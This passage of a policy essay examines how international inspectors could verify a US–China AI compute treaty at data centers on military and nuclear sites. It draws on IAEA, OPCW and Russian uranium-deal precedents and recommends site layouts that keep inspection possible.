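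Power is easier to observe from a distance. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, and all the federal projects with a known size are far larger. But satellites can't show how the chips are being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the operator's account of its work against power meters inside the building. Inspectors would rerun some of the declared jobs on a small set of computers that both sides trusted. They would then compare the computing that all the declared jobs should have needed with the total implied by the meter readings. If the declared jobs accounted for only 70% of the total, the operator would have to explain the rest. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools.

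Inspectors would find it hardest to check what the chips are training. The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a third of the number the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve the run in writing before it began.

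AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler method called "whole-lab inspection". The US and China would place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could question employees and read code, internal messages and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Much of the evidence about a model trained at Portsmouth would then be at OpenAI's offices in California rather than at the nuclear site. Inspectors would still need to visit the data center to check that the records were genuine and complete.

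| Task | What inspectors could do from outside | What they would have to do inside |
|---|---|---|
| Find the data center | Study satellite images and electricity use | Nothing |
| Count the chips | Compare the register with makers' sales records | Check serial numbers and install cameras |
| Measure the power | Estimate it from cooling equipment and grid data | Install meters and check them for tampering |
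| Check the training | Interview staff and read records at the developer's offices | Install devices that monitor traffic between chips |

Inspectors would therefore need to enter at the start, but they could do much of the later work remotely. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, recommend this approach after comparing 33 arms control treaties. Inspectors would rely first on remote monitoring, but would also visit the largest data centers routinely and others when something looked wrong.

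### Why a base could keep them out

At a private campus, inspectors would deal mainly with the company. At Savannah River, they would also have to pass federal guards, and NNSA would want to vet them, plan a route that avoided the weapons work and escort them. Under the draft treaty, some inspectors would be Chinese officials visiting a site that supplies material for American warheads.

Delaying inspectors by a day or two would barely affect a chip count, because nobody could quietly remove 100,000 chips overnight. But it could ruin a check on AI training, since an operator can stop a program and delete files in minutes.

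The government could also use classified work nearby as an excuse to refuse inspections. Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, because armies and intelligence agencies would probably reject the treaty otherwise. That concession is sensible for a small military computer center, but it could become a loophole at a three-gigawatt commercial campus on an Army base. China could respond by moving its own largest data centers onto military land and claiming the same exemption.

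*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem a "transparency-security tradeoff", because the openness needed to prove compliance may make a country less secure. Its best practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, but the federal land program often puts it at or near them.

Governments have given up important agreements over disputes about inspections. In 1963 Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Moscow offered three. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections. War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government would accept. In the 1990s the US drug industry also lobbied against a system for verifying the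 ban on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

### Inspectors at Blue Grass, Portsmouth and Paducah

The Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, one of the nine bases in the Army's November 2026 offer, used to store chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) spent three days there in April 2021, on their 25th inspection of the stockpile. According to the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*, the inspectors accounted for every chemical weapon in storage and reviewed the paperwork for those the Army had sent for destruction since October. Staff from a Pentagon agency escorted the inspectors.

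OPCW (2023) confirmed that the Army destroyed the last weapon in July 2023. Inspectors returned in August to check that none remained. The Army also stored chemical weapons at Pine Bluff and near Tooele, two other bases in the offer, so the treaty's inspection rules presumably applied there too.

Russian monitors had access to Portsmouth and Paducah under a 1993 agreement in which Russia diluted 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, much of it from dismantled warheads, and sold it to the United States as fuel for power plants. Russia wanted proof that the uranium would not be used in weapons again, and the United States wanted to confirm that it had come from weapons in the first place.

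Each country therefore let the other's monitors in. Russia set up an office at the Portsmouth plant and could send monitors to the American factories that made the fuel. The United States had continuous access to one Russian plant and made periodic visits to three others, according to *HEU Transparency Program*. As the deal ended in 2013, Paducah's final records were to go to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, under Department of Energy (2013) procedures.

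The 1993 agreement for the United States to buy Russian uranium is the closest precedent for an AI agreement with China, because the two rival governments monitored each other's industrial plants while commercial work continued. Both countries also benefited, since Russia earned money and the United States got fuel. An AI agreement would need to benefit both sides too, for example by giving the United States access to China's data centers.

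### Monthly visits to two weapons sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has inspected plutonium at Savannah River and uranium at Y-12 in Oak Ridge. The Savannah River inspections are the most useful precedent for admitting international inspectors to that site.

The United States agreed to inspections voluntarily. In the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons complained that a proposed treaty would subject their nuclear industries to costly inspections that American companies would escape. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American nuclear facilities too, except those with "direct national security significance", according to DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a guide from a Pentagon program that prepared sites for inspections. The United States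 and the International Atomic Energy Agency signed an agreement in 1977, and it took effect in 1980.

Adding a weapons site was much quicker once the agreement existed. In September 1993 President Bill Clinton offered to put surplus weapons material under inspection. A year later the IAEA chose a facility at Oak Ridge and began work, according to *Offering excess US fissile materials for IAEA safeguards*.

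*IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, by White-Horton and Lane, describes how visits were arranged. The IAEA told the US mission in Vienna when its inspectors planned to come, and the mission passed the dates, place and inspectors' names to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Staff there confirmed that the United States had approved the inspectors and that their security checks were up to date, then alerted the site. Inspectors normally visited Y-12 and Savannah River monthly. From 1994 to about 2017, the IAEA carried out more than 600 inspections at five Energy Department facilities.

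The inspections covered only particular storage areas at each site. At Y-12, inspectors checked highly enriched uranium in a vault while the rest of the plant kept making warhead parts. The last inspection there was in April 2009. At Savannah River, they checked surplus plutonium in a storage building called K-Area, and were still visiting monthly in about 2017.

#### How the United States protected its secrets

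The United States decided which facilities the IAEA could choose from. In about 2017, its list had roughly 300 facilities, including 29 that the Energy Department ran. Even at a listed facility, the United States could refuse access to any activity, location or information with direct national security significance. It could also take a facility off the list, as it did with Y-12 in 2010, after the IAEA had stopped inspecting the uranium there.

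The operator of each chosen facility then filled in a confidential questionnaire about the building's layout and how material moved through it. The facility and the IAEA used the answers to agree on a document setting out what inspectors would do there, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Inspectors normally gave notice before they came.

Managed access lets inspectors check one thing while nearby secrets stay covered. An IAEA inspector had to confirm that the uranium was still in the vault, but didn't need to know what workers were making in the next building. American officials had practiced this in the 1960s, holding mock inspections at Y-12, Paducah and other plants under a program called Project Cloud Gap, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The mock inspectors watched workers take apart and melt down uranium parts, and carried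 little more than cameras, scales and radiation detectors.

Managed access can be even more limited. Under a 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years without the right to go inside. They watched the gate and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. A similar team outside a data center could make sure nobody brought in undeclared chips.

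These precedents are good evidence against the claim that guards and clearances make inspection impossible. The IAEA carried out hundreds of inspections at the two most sensitive Energy Department sites in the land program. But the precedents are weak evidence of whether the United States would admit inspectors when it had something to lose. It had declared the uranium and plutonium surplus and wanted to show the world that it was keeping its word. It also chose which facilities to offer, and a treaty that let each country choose which data centers to open would not reassure anyone.

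### Why computing is harder to inspect than uranium

If someone removes a container of plutonium the day after an inspection, it will still be missing a month later, and a broken seal may reveal the theft. But a data center can switch from answering customers' questions to training a banned model without moving anything.

Monthly visits would achieve little because a large data center could easily reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations between them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform that many. A one-gigawatt data center like the one planned for Savannah River could hold the equivalent of about a million H100s, which in theory could reach the limit in about 17 minutes. It would take longer in practice because nobody can divide a training run perfectly among a million chips.

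The monitoring equipment would therefore have to run all the time, and inspectors would mainly check that nobody had interfered with it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors could examine a small random sample of chip racks. Suppose a campus has 10,000 racks and the operator has tampered with the monitors on 1% of them. Inspectors who checked 300 racks at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the tampered racks, without needing to see any code or models.

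Random checks are much weaker against a smaller deception. If the operator had tampered with only ten racks, the same inspection would have about a 26% chance of finding one. Ten racks of 72 chips could reach the treaty's limit in 16 days, even if each chip were no faster than an H100. Inspectors would also need evidence such as power readings and staff interviews.

Managed access would also have to change. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it lets a host protect its secrets during some inspections by covering equipment and logging off computers, but at a data center those steps would hide what the inspectors had come to check.

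Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that chemical inspectors can test for sarin, a nerve agent, whereas AI inspectors might have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous. They add that the rules would need constant revision, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, and that skilled inspectors would be hard to keep. An international inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn more than $500,000.

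#### Trade secrets

A company's training code and data may be worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who reads them can remember their contents. AI Frontiers argues that inspections would reveal little more than governments can already steal easily. That may be true of China's best hackers today, but it is a poor reason for OpenAI to welcome Chinese inspectors, especially if it is spending heavily to stop China from stealing its secrets.

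Baker and colleagues propose a better option, using devices that would analyze the data confidentially and show inspectors only whether the work matched the operator's declaration. But each government would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the devices. The technology is also unfinished, and for now it is less ready to use than methods that reveal more about a model.

This problem would be just as serious on private land. On a base, inspectors would have to be kept from military secrets as well as the company's, but managed access has a much better record of protecting military secrets than company ones.

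### Choices to make before construction

The government could keep inspection possible at most sites without agreeing to any treaty now.

Giving the data center its own gate and road would help most, because inspectors could then reach it without crossing the base, and the commander would have less reason to turn them away. The Air Force's plan to move its fences would have this effect. At Savannah River, a plot at the edge of the site would suit inspectors best if it were also near a public road.

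The data center should also have its own power meters, installed on the lines that supply it. If one plant supplied both the data center and a base, a meter at the plant would show their combined use. Inspectors would then have to subtract the base's share, which the military might want to keep secret.

The Army's plans for its own computers are a bigger obstacle. If Army servers shared a building with commercial ones at Fort Bliss or Dugway, the Army could reasonably keep foreigners out of the whole building. Scher and colleagues propose that countries avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers for a similar reason, though they do not consider this essential. In its November offer, the Army favors a building designed for Top Secret work, which would be among the hardest to open to a Chinese inspector. The Army should confine such work to a separate building.

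Developers could leave room for cameras, meters and network monitors, and keep a record of every chip's serial number from the day it arrives. The IAEA already publishes advice on designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect, and the Energy Department could write similar advice for data centers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends starting a project on verifying AI treaties at one of the department's laboratories. Idaho or Oak Ridge could equip one building with meters and cameras, then have American teams play the inspectors and the cheating operator, much as officials did in Project Cloud Gap.

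A lease could also require the tenant to admit inspectors under any AI agreement the United States joins, and require the base to provide an escort within, say, 12 hours. It is unclear whether any lease has such a clause, since most leases are still unsigned. The government often keeps inspection rights on federal land, but these are for its own officials and would not automatically extend to foreign inspectors.

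The clause would avoid arguments later, but Congress could still impose the same duty on tenants by law, as it did on chemical companies in 1998 after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Moving a finished data center away from a weapons plant or separating its wiring from a base's would be much harder. NNSA and the Army therefore need to settle the layout before construction, even if they leave the legal terms for later.
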